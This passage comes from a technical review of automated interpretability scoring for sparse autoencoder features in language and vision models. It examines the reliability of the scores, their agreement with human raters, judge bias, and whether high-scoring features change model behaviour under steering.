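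They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If every feature keeps its own score, the ICC is 1. If two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for different features, it is about 0, and estimates can fall slightly below that. By the usual convention, anything under 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or more is good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus:

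| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | -0.02, -0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | -0.01, -0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation scores were stable when only the wording changed, but after a new draw, a feature's score was almost unrelated to its earlier one. Detection scores were the most stable under a new explainer. Fuzzing scores were unstable in every case, even when a paraphrase kept the meaning the same.

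A new draw can change a score without changing the description. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", and the other two produced close variants. The simulation scores ranged from -0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65. The researchers attribute the variation to the test passages.

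Some of this instability may be specific to their procedure. Across the five draws, average simulation scores ranged from -0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from -0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus, and the draws were in the same order on both models. Something common to all features, such as how the code selects test passages, probably moved their scores together. The ICC for draws counts such a shift as instability even if no feature changes rank.

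The printed simulation prompt also specifies one number per passage, although the paper describes a prediction for every token. If predicted and actual activations were unrelated, correlations computed from 10 to 20 numbers would have a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.33 by chance. The standard deviations within each draw were similar, between 0.21 and 0.35, so ordinary simulation, which uses hundreds of tokens, may be much less noisy.

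Fuzzing had a different problem, because its scores on the two models averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. When nearly all features score close to chance, their scores differ little, so even modest noise makes the ICC low.

A low ICC across corpora is also harder to interpret, because a feature may behave differently on code than on Wikipedia. One Pythia feature was described as being about diseases based on Wikipedia text and about computer viruses based on GitHub text, with simulation scores of 0.69 and 0.79. The researchers suggest it represents a broad idea of infection. A feature that mostly tracked words common to both subjects could produce the same scores, so even a stable score doesn't show whether the feature is abstract.

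### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Suppose feature A scores 0.9 on one draw and 0.5 on the next, while feature B does the reverse. The average of the two features is 0.7 on both draws, but their ranking has reversed. Anyone who uses the scores to choose features for steering or closer study could therefore choose a different feature depending on the draw.

Detection on Pythia shows the same pattern. The average score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the lists of the ten highest-scoring features from any two draws had, on average, fewer than one feature in common. That is about twice the 0.4 expected from random lists. For simulation, the overlap was slightly below chance.

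The top ten features can change even when the ICC is good. Detection had an ICC of 0.75 when the explainer changed on Pythia, but the reported overlap implies that the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. Ties may partly explain this. Every detection score that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* prints for an individual feature is a multiple of 0.05, and the averages are close to 0.64 with little spread, so many features probably tied for the last places on each list.

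Rankings can be more stable than this. Chen had Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, simulate 49 GPT-2 features on two sets of passages that differed in length and composition. The feature rankings from the two sets had a correlation of 0.73. Jev used the same descriptions both times and made several hundred token-level predictions per feature in each set, which probably made the rankings more stable.

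The instability also affects comparisons between SAE designs. Together, the four choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than SAE design did, on every score and both models. The exact shares are uncertain. For simulation on Pythia, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes 59% of the variation to the draw and less than 7% to design in its text, but 50% and 2% in its table. One design, Matryoshka, scored 0.44 standard deviations below a standard SAE on simulation but almost exactly the same on fuzzing. If two papers used different corpora and a single draw each, a difference between their results could easily come from those choices.

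All of this concerns reliability, or whether a score repeats. The researchers say they did not test validity, or whether the score measures interpretability. They also used only one judge and one layer of each model. Chen points out that a shortcut present in every setting, such as a telltale number of marked tokens, adds no variation to the scores, so this kind of study cannot detect it.

### Agreement with people

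Comparing scores with human ratings is one way to look for bias. Paulo and colleagues collected ratings of 81 descriptions on 700 passages, at least five for each feature. Raters chose among four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The average ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The correlations were much lower, at 0.34 and 0.32, for two scores that use less compute and don't ask a judge for explicit answers.

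It may seem odd that fuzzing agrees best with people if it is so unreliable. Noise limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. If the errors in two measurements are independent, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of either one's reliability $R$:

$$r \le \sqrt{R}$$

A correlation of 0.69 therefore requires a reliability of at least $0.69^2 \approx 0.48$, but the highest ICC for fuzzing in the table is 0.35. This suggests that the two groups' versions of fuzzing were not equally noisy. The comparison is rough because 0.69 is a rank correlation and reliability depends on what researchers vary. Paulo and colleagues report a median fuzzing score of about 0.76, which is far enough above chance for features to differ in their scores. The poor results in the table are better evidence against one version of fuzzing than against fuzzing in general.

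Newer judges also agree with people on individual answers. In *C2R* (2026), which proposes a way to train SAEs, three people repeated the work of the explainer and judge on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. When the larger GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini, the new scores correlated above 0.81 with the originals for every training method.

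This agreement shows that a judge applies descriptions much as a person would. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are right, because people who see the same examples as the judge can make the same mistakes. If none of the passages mentions a riverbank, a person will also accept "the word 'bank'" as the description of a feature that responds only to the financial sense. An unusually easy sample can also increase agreement by raising both the judge's and the person's scores for the same feature.

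People can catch such errors if they have evidence the judge lacks, such as counterexamples they write themselves or the results of steering. But experts' explanations can also be subjective or incomplete, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies automated explanations of what model components do in particular tasks.

### Nineteen failures in 50 descriptions

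Parkhamchuk and Payne looked for such errors by hand and described the results in a LessWrong post about interpretability agents. They examined the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The descriptions came from Delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released. They judged each description by five criteria, including whether it covered weak activations and mentioned clear effects on the output. Nineteen of the 50 failed:

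| Failure | Features |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Output feature described only by its inputs | 7 |
| False | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

The 38% failure rate comes from only 50 features, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Other researchers might also choose different criteria. One of the false descriptions was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". An unclear description listed days and times in 89 words, although 14 words about event announcements would have been enough.

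The seven output features matter most for causal meaning. Delphi doesn't include the tokens a feature promotes in the explainer's input, so the explainer has no evidence of the feature's effect on the output. A stronger explainer given the same examples would still have to guess that effect.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could write test sentences, look up promoted tokens and steer the model. On 27 features, its descriptions averaged 80.9% on detection, compared with 85.1% for Delphi's. The agent rarely used steering, because learning what a feature does didn't improve the agent's score. Human experts with similar tools averaged only 58.0%, even though they wrote their descriptions to meet the five criteria.

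One feature gives unusually clear evidence of bias in the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every passage that fits the shorter description also fits the longer one, so the longer one shouldn't cause more misses. The two extra phrases seldom appear in random passages, so they can't explain many false alarms. The judge most likely had trouble applying the longer description.

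Another human description said that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. It scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The low score is due more to the test than to the judge, because detection measures how well a description identifies the passages that activate the feature, and this one describes the feature's effect.

Scores also fell as features became less tied to a single token. The best descriptions averaged 91.6% across detection, fuzzing and a third score for the five features with at least half their activation on one token, and 76.7% for the five with less than a tenth on any one token. This could mean that the judge favors shallow features, but features with no dominant token may also be harder to describe correctly.

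Noise can add to the bias when an agent or researchers choose the best of many scores. On one feature, the agent tried 45 rewordings to gain about two percentage points. If the scores of 45 equally good wordings have a standard deviation of one point, the highest will be about 2.2 points above the average by luck alone. Rescoring the highest-scoring wording on new passages would remove most of that advantage.

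### Surface cues

Research on language models as judges in other settings gives another reason to expect bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that rated answers from 1 to 10. Cues such as length and tone could change the ratings even when the content stayed the same.

Only part of this applies to a judge that predicts activations, because it doesn't rate the description and an impressive tone therefore can't directly raise the score. Wording could still change how the judge interprets a description. In the paraphrase tests, which measured this directly, rewording had little effect on detection but a large effect on fuzzing. Shorter descriptions didn't always score better. A ten-word limit lowered simulation and detection scores on Apertus and made little difference on Pythia.

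The position of the marks can also affect fuzzing judges. Neuronpedia's stored passages usually have the strongest activation in the middle. Chen found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if its middle token was unmarked. Passages with an unmarked middle token may be harder to judge, but the difference for Llama 3.1 70B was only 3.6 points, which could be chance. The larger gap therefore seems at least partly specific to Gemini.

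### Scoring without a written description

Another remedy is to remove the description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes intruder detection, in which the judge receives five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four, and about as many random tokens are marked in the intruder. The feature's score is the share of tests in which the judge identifies the intruder, compared with 20% for random guessing.

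This avoids errors by the explainer and effects from a description's length or wording. It also allows for features that people recognize from examples but can't easily put into words. The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small model, and averaged 65%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

People's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude Sonnet 3.5's. The earlier study found a lower correlation for fuzzing, 0.69, but its people and judge had different tasks, which would lower the correlation. On 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. The choice of judge still matters, since Llama 3.1 8B got only 27% of the tests right.

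The method can also test whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. In a variant, all five passages activated the feature, but one activated it more or less strongly than the rest. If strength made no difference to meaning, the judge would have to guess. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating passage among four strong ones 51% of the time, which suggests that for many features, the passages that activate them weakly look different from those that activate them strongly.

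Intruder detection still makes shallow features easy. If "bank" is marked in four passages and "went" in the fifth, the judge can find the intruder from the marked words alone. It is much harder to pick out a sincere compliment from four sarcastic ones that have no words in common. Passages about river banks also would not often appear as intruders, since the method draws intruders from passages that activate any other feature.

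It doesn't measure causal effect either, because the choice of passages depends only on when the feature is active. The researchers acknowledge that activation-based scoring in general has this limitation.

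## Color, texture and objects in image models

Image models are a good place to test whether auto-interpretability scores favor shallow features, because their features range from patches of green to whole apples. A full test would sort features into types such as color, texture, part and object, compare the scores of each type, and then steer or ablate the same features to measure their effects. No published study seems to have done all of this, but several have done part of it. Their results suggest that any bias depends heavily on how researchers present the images to the explainer.

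### From tokens to patches

Most of these studies use vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares called patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. An SAE trained on patches gives each feature one activation per patch, so researchers can map where in an image the feature is active.

The judge is harder to carry over to image models, because a text-only model can't see an image patch. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5, which looks at panels of seven images, describes the concept, and rates how well that concept explains the active regions. Because the model grades its own description using the same panel it wrote it from, the score doesn't test whether the description can predict the feature's activations.

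*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute or object. If only a bird's color differs, a color feature should respond differently to the two images and a shape feature should not. This method changes the image rather than the feature, so it tests what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the model.

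### Sixteen captions per image

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, kept the original simulation score and translated the images into words:

1. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 writes a caption for each of the 16 squares.
2. The explainer, a Gemma model, reads the captions from five strongly activating images, along with the feature's activation on each square, from 0 to 10. It infers what the active squares have in common.
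3. The judge, the same Gemma model, reads the description and the captions from ten new images, five strongly activating and five random. It predicts the activation on all 160 squares, and the correlation with the true values is the score.

Neither the explainer nor the judge sees an image, but the captions still carry information about the features. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score in one setup from 0.354 to -0.014. Across 27 combinations of vision model, dataset and SAE design, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could come from a mistake by the captioner, explainer or judge, even if the feature is easy to interpret.

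They also ran a user study in which people did the explainer's and judge's tasks for two features, one active on branches and one on water. Sixteen participants gave usable answers. Participants saw the actual images and used a simpler scale from 0 to 2. Their scores on individual images had a correlation of 0.62 with Gemma's, but with only 14 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma scored higher than the average participant on both features, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

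Branches and water both have a distinctive texture that shows even in a small square. The study therefore provides little evidence about features for objects that people recognize only as a whole.

### Do captions push descriptions toward texture?

The wording of the prompts is one reason to suspect that they do. The captioner's prompt includes the instruction to "describe the texture, shapes, and colors", and the explainer's prompt gives "shape, texture, color, object part" as examples of concepts. Another reason is the size of the squares, which are 56 pixels on each side. In a photograph of a bird, a square that small may contain only feathers, so the explainer might receive evidence about a "bird" feature as a series of brown and white patterns.

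This is an inference, since Chiaburu and colleagues tried no other caption prompt and did not compare types of feature. Some of their examples support it. Gemma's description of the branches feature mentions the "rough texture, knots, twists, and organic shapes of tree branches", while some participants wrote only "tree branches" or "background/tree". But other participants mentioned color and texture, and many captions name objects, such as a bird's wing or a bird on a branch.

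A description can also score well despite missing part of the pattern. Gemma described one feature as responding to green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass, and the description scored 0.76. Yet one of the squares shown to the explainer, captioned as blue and white sky, had an activation of 6, the same as a curled green leaf and higher than a square of grass, which had 5. Two squares of feathers had activations of 3. The feature may partly respond to the background behind birds, although its activation on a square of water in the test images was only 2.

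Even if captions make descriptions sound more like textures, texture features won't necessarily score higher. If they did, scores might be highest in the earliest layers, where features for colors and lines are common. In the one model that Chiaburu and colleagues checked, average scores didn't decline steadily with depth: they were 0.299 in layer 2, 0.397 in layer 5, 0.297 in layer 8 and 0.349 in the final layer. This comparison is rough because each captioned square covers many of the model's own patches, and averaging over them can blur the fine patterns that early features track.

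### Image scores that disagree

The main conclusion of Chiaburu and colleagues is that the usual measures of interpretability don't agree with one another. They compared their score with the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_i \sum_{l \neq i} a_i a_l S_{il}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$ according to a second vision model. The 27 reported averages give a correlation of about -0.33 between the two scores. Neither score had a correlation as strong as 0.6 with reconstruction quality, sparsity or dictionary structure.

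The formula probably explains some of the disagreement. It divides by the total number of image pairs, including pairs on which the feature is inactive. If a feature is active on 1% of images, its score can't exceed about $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, even if those images are identical. Rare features therefore get low monosemanticity scores even when their meaning is clear.

The correlations are also between averages for whole SAEs, so two scores could rank the features within each SAE the same way and still have unrelated averages. The result is a good reason not to substitute one measure for another when comparing SAEs, but it doesn't show whether either measure favors color and texture.

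### Asking a model what it sees in a blank image

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) described features without showing the explainer any images that activate them. They used vision-language models, in which a vision encoder passes its output to a language model. They gave the encoder a plain white image and steered with one feature at every position in one layer, at a strength that had worked well on 500 other features. They asked the language model to describe the highlighted element in a sentence, with a prompt that allowed for anything from a low-level visual feature to an abstract concept.

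They compared this with the usual method, which shows the explainer the five images that activate the feature most. In the masked version, they hid every patch where the feature was inactive. In the heatmap version, they tinted the active patches green and left the rest visible. A hybrid method combined the top images with steering.

To score a description, they had the image generator Stable Diffusion draw pictures of it. The AUROC is the chance that one of these pictures activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so guessing gives 0.5:

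| Explainer's evidence | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images, masked | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heatmap | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, masked | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid, heatmap | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst in every column, but adding it to top images always helped, so steering gives the explainer information that the images do not.

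This study includes scores for its random controls, unlike the comparison of random dictionaries on CLIP by Korznikov and colleagues. On 1,000 features from Gemma's middle layer, steering with each feature's own direction gave an AUROC of 0.691. Random directions of the same length gave 0.439, and directions belonging to other features gave 0.448. The controls matter because the largest Gemma model described a bird in flight when given the white image with no steering.

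Another of their scores separates real features from random directions less well. It measures the overlap between the region where a feature is active and the region that a segmentation model selects based on the description. Real features averaged 0.204 and random directions averaged 0.149, nearly three quarters as much.

Steering helps produce the descriptions, but the AUROC still measures how well a description predicts activation, unlike the steering-based scores proposed for text models.

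### Branches described as birds

Ferrando and colleagues noticed that top images often led the explainer to describe the wrong part of the scene, an error they call contextual bias. The explainer wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from one feature's top images. With steering, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. The hybrid description was "Flowering tree branch." Photographs of branches often contain birds, so the explainer names the bird even if the feature tracks the branch.

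To measure the error, they took the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap score between the two methods and had Gemma classify each description as background, animal or other. For 125 features, using top images with heatmaps changed the description from background to animal. The paper's table lists this as 47.7% for Gemma, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%, which is the percentage listed for the same count in InternVL3. The hybrid method reduced the count only slightly, to 116 in Gemma and 117 in InternVL3.

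This error counts against the claim that scoring favors color and texture, since the explainer replaced a background pattern with an object. But the researchers chose the features on which the methods disagreed most, so 41.7% is not an estimate for features in general. Steering's count of zero errors is also less impressive than it looks, apparently because the comparison starts from features with background descriptions from steering.

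The display made a much bigger difference than the hybrid method. With masks instead of heatmaps, the number of animal descriptions fell from 125 to 23 in Gemma and to 19 in InternVL3. Yet heatmaps had the higher AUROC for both models, possibly because AUROC does not penalize this kind of error much. A generated picture of a bird on a branch also contains a branch, so it will activate a branch feature even though the description names the bird first.

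### Active in one place, caused by another

Masks create a different problem when the evidence for a feature lies outside the region where the feature is active. Attention lets a vision transformer move information between patches, so a feature can be active on a patch of floor because of something elsewhere in the image.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a "despair" feature in CLIP. In one image, the feature is most active on the background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the image drive the activation. Masking the inactive patches could hide the pills and leave the explainer with only the floor.

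Han and colleagues trace an activation back through the network and score each image patch by how much it contributed. They checked the method by starting with a blank image and restoring patches in order of importance. Across the layers they tested, the feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by contribution than by activation. "Causal" in their title refers to what causes the feature to activate, not its effect on the model's output.

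They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches between the active region and the responsible region were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% in layer 22. The examples in late layers included abstract or composite concepts such as "knight in armour" and "three". This supports a version of the claim, because an explainer that relies on active regions will have more trouble with such features than with a patch of green. But the 14% figure depends on one group's judgment of a small sample.

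The relevant property may be how local a feature is, not whether it tracks a color or an object. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people understood SAE features from six vision transformers. Participants studied images that activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

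People did better on both tasks with models whose features were active in smaller, more concentrated regions. The rank correlation with this locality was 0.91 for clicking in the right place and 0.99 for how well the descriptions fit the images. People also did better with models whose measure of similarity matched human judgments about broad categories. A match on fine visual detail made no clear difference, though it should have if surface properties alone made features understandable. With only six models, these correlations can't show that locality is the cause, and they compare whole models instead of individual features.

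### Color and texture in an image generator

Ferrando and colleagues report that steering revealed lower-level features, including surface textures and repeating patterns. In the top-activating images, more noticeable objects may have hidden these features. But steering could also make other features look like textures, because it adds the same direction at every position, and textures typically repeat uniformly.

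An earlier study of the image generator SDXL Turbo gives some evidence for this second explanation. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on four blocks of the network and steered with the features while it generated images. They measured three properties in each block:

- **Similarity:** how alike a feature's activating images are, according to CLIP.
- **Texture:** how well CLIP matches the word "texture" to an image generated from an empty prompt, with only that feature switched on in the block.
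- **Color distance:** how far the pixels in the active region are from their average color. Lower values mean a more uniform color.

| Block and suggested role | Similarity | Texture | Color distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1, composition | 0.76 | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0, unclear | 0.70 | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0, local detail | 0.74 | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1, color and style | 0.73 | 0.20 | 73.8 |
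| Random images | 0.57 | 0.13 | 90.7 |

The style block has the highest texture score and the most uniform colors, as expected from its suggested role. Its texture score is even higher than the 0.18 for photographs of real textures.

The detail block also scores 0.18, although many of its features are active on object parts such as the buttons of a suit, a collar or an animal's jaw. Surkov and colleagues found no connection between the texture-like images produced by steering this block's features and the images that activate those features. So steering a feature across a whole image can produce something like a texture even when the feature is active on an object part. SDXL Turbo works differently from the encoders that Ferrando and colleagues steered, so this is a reason to be cautious about their low-level descriptions but doesn't prove them wrong.

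Color and texture features can be shallow and still change what the model draws. Surkov and colleagues strengthened each feature by ten times its original activation and measured the change in pixel color, which can be at most 765. For features in the style block, the average change was 98.9 where the feature was active and 34.7 where it was not. For the composition block, the averages were 128.9 and 105.6. (The table's caption gives the two regions in the opposite order, but the text says that style features have a stronger effect inside the active area.)

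The same study offers little sign that automated descriptions favor color and texture features. GPT-4o wrote usable captions for the composition block, but the researchers found its captions for the other blocks unsatisfactory. If color and texture were especially easy to describe, the style block should have done well. Surkov and colleagues link the difference to the subtler effects of features outside the composition block. The style block also didn't have the highest similarity score, though that score measures how alike the activating images are, not how well a description predicts activation.

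For the composition block, the researchers also compared captions with the results of steering. The average CLIP similarity between a feature's caption and the image made by switching the feature on with an empty prompt was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for images that activated the feature and 0.12 for random images. GPT-4o wrote the captions without access to the steered images, so the captions contained information about the features' effects. The researchers could not make the same comparison for color and texture because they had no usable captions for the style block.

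### Hand-labeled features and ablation

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closest to the missing test, but researchers labeled the features by hand instead of using a judge. They labeled about 6,600 SAE features, 200 from every layer of three vision models. Colors and lines were common in early layers, while objects and their parts were more common later.

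In a separate blind test, the researchers and 16 non-experts rated whether features were interpretable, with "yes" counting as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle, where some features, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point, took more effort to recognize. Ratings therefore didn't fall steadily as features became less like colors and textures. The ratings may partly reflect confidence, which can be misleading. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model on which they clicked least accurately.

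The researchers also used ablation to test features that had misled an image classifier. Freight cars in the training photographs often have graffiti, and the classifier had learned to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. When the researchers ablated features of this kind for seven classes, the classifier's average AUC for distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. A graffiti feature is easy to recognize and has little to do with what a freight car is, but it affected the classifier's predictions.

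The study compares ratings by layer and ablates features chosen for their role in particular predictions, so it does not show whether the features people rate highly tend to have larger effects. The researchers planned to release their labels, which others could use to sample equal numbers of color, texture, part and object features. They could then score the features' descriptions automatically and ablate every sampled feature.

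## Whether high-scoring features change what a model does

The edited network showed that a feature's score doesn't have to match its effect, but the two might still be correlated in ordinary trained models. Researchers have measured this correlation more often in language models than in image models, and it looks weak at best. However, much of the evidence comes from averages over many features or from measures that only resemble an auto-interpretability score.

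### GPT-4's descriptions of neurons

An early test used the GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions that OpenAI published in 2023. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, drew 300 neurons at random from those whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. (Some of the same researchers later built RAVEL.)

Before looking at a neuron's effect, the researchers tested whether its description matched when it was active. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each description and wrote a sentence around each one. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of them. The researchers also collected text on which the neuron was active, and the description covered only half of it. One neuron described as "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday". Even the highest-scoring descriptions of 2023 were therefore often wrong about when a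 neuron is active.

The causal test swapped activations between prompts, as RAVEL later did. For example, if some neurons represent the year, inserting their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024.

Huang and colleagues ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, with tasks such as converting miles to kilometers and naming a country's capital. They swapped a growing share of the neurons in a layer and chose which to swap first in three ways:

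- at random;
- by GPT-4's score for a description that matched the concept;
- by how selectively each neuron was active on the concept's words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's score worked about as well as choosing them at random. It worked better for numbers, but still far worse than choosing neurons by how selectively they activated. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that activated most selectively accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

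That last method also uses only activations, so activations did contain information about causal effect, at least in the first layer and on the test prompts. The information was lost somewhere between the activations and the scored descriptions, as we would expect if the descriptions missed half of what activated the neurons. The result is strong evidence against those particular descriptions but weaker evidence about better ones. It also concerns groups of neurons, because the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

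### Ninety SAEs compared

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports the largest direct comparison between auto-interpretability scores and steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's interpretability by its SAEBench score, averaged over 100 features.

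They measured steering on the same 100 features with the procedure from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The model answered ten everyday instructions while the researchers added a feature's direction to its activations. Five instructions served to choose the best of six strengths, and the other five to measure the result. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the feature's concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

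$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, as when an answer is about cake but ignores the instruction.

Kendall's coefficient is the share of SAE pairs that the interpretability and steering scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across all 90 SAEs, it was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

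The relation depended on how many features each SAE kept active:

| Active features per token, approximately | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | -0.22 |
| 820 | -0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first value is clearly different from zero. The six values average 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Some of the overall association may therefore come from sparsity. Sparser SAEs tended to have higher interpretability scores, and if they also steer better, the two scores will rise together even if neither depends on the other.

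The two scores may also be linked because both depend on the feature's description. GPT-4o-mini checked the steered text for the feature's concept, which seems to come from the automated description of what activates the feature. A wrong description would then lower both scores. A feature with an accurate description would still lose points for steering if its output meaning differs from its input meaning, as it did for most of the features that Liu, Li and colleagues sorted. The coefficient of 0.298 therefore partly reflects whether a description of the input also names the output, not only how much a feature affects the model.

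Like the comparison of image scores, the study uses averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't settle whether the two scores are related across individual features. The researchers could check this with the same data, because they had both scores for 100 features in each SAE. Other comparisons of individual features give little reason to expect a strong positive relation. Delisle and Tan found that the relation was positive in some models and negative in others, and Paulo and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between fuzzing and their intervention score.

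### Choosing features by token confidence

The researchers suspected that features with little effect were obscuring the relation, so they looked for a quick way to find the effective ones. They gave the model the neutral opening "From my experience," and amplified one feature by a factor of ten. The change in token confidence compares the probability of the model's most likely next token before and after:

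$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}$$

If the highest token probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is about -1.39, even if the most likely token changes. The calculation does not use the feature's description. The researchers kept the features with the largest changes in either direction.

Average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several selections of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

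*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* then compares each SAE's interpretability score with its percentage gain in steering score from this selection, and finds a Kendall's coefficient of -0.069, indistinguishable from zero. The abstract describes this as the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishing among the most effective features. But a larger percentage gain doesn't necessarily mean better steering. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 100%, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.35 gains only 75% and still steers better. If more interpretable SAEs start with higher steering scores, dividing by the starting score also pushes the coefficient down. Interpretability didn't predict which SAEs would benefit most from selection, but it may still predict how well the selected features steer.

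### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured single features. They began with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the scoring of next tokens, directly to a feature's decoder direction. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction most favors. They defined two scores from the list:

- **Input score:** the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list.
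- **Output score:** how much more likely a token from the list becomes after "In my experience," when the feature is amplified.

For the output score, they take the highest-ranked token from the list, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

with and without amplification. The output score is the difference. It is close to 1 if the feature makes one of its own tokens almost certain.

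In Gemma 2 2B, a layer 8 feature that is active on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Steering with it at moderate strength didn't move the text toward its concept, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. By contrast, a layer 22 feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength led the model to continue a sentence with a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess".

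Most of the 6,800 features from Gemma 2 2B and 9B scored near zero on at least one of the two measures. Features in the first half of each model typically had high input scores, while those in the last third typically had high output scores. In between, both scores were usually low. The few features that scored high on both often promoted a word that goes with their main token instead of the token itself. For example, steering with a "contact" feature made the model write about "lenses".

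Arad and colleagues show that a feature seldom promotes the same tokens that activate it, which agrees with the separation between layers that Liu and Deng found. This doesn't prove that interpretable features have little effect, because the input score is not an auto-interpretability score. It compares the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens that its decoder direction promotes. A feature that is active just before people mention hair could have an accurate description and an input score of 0.

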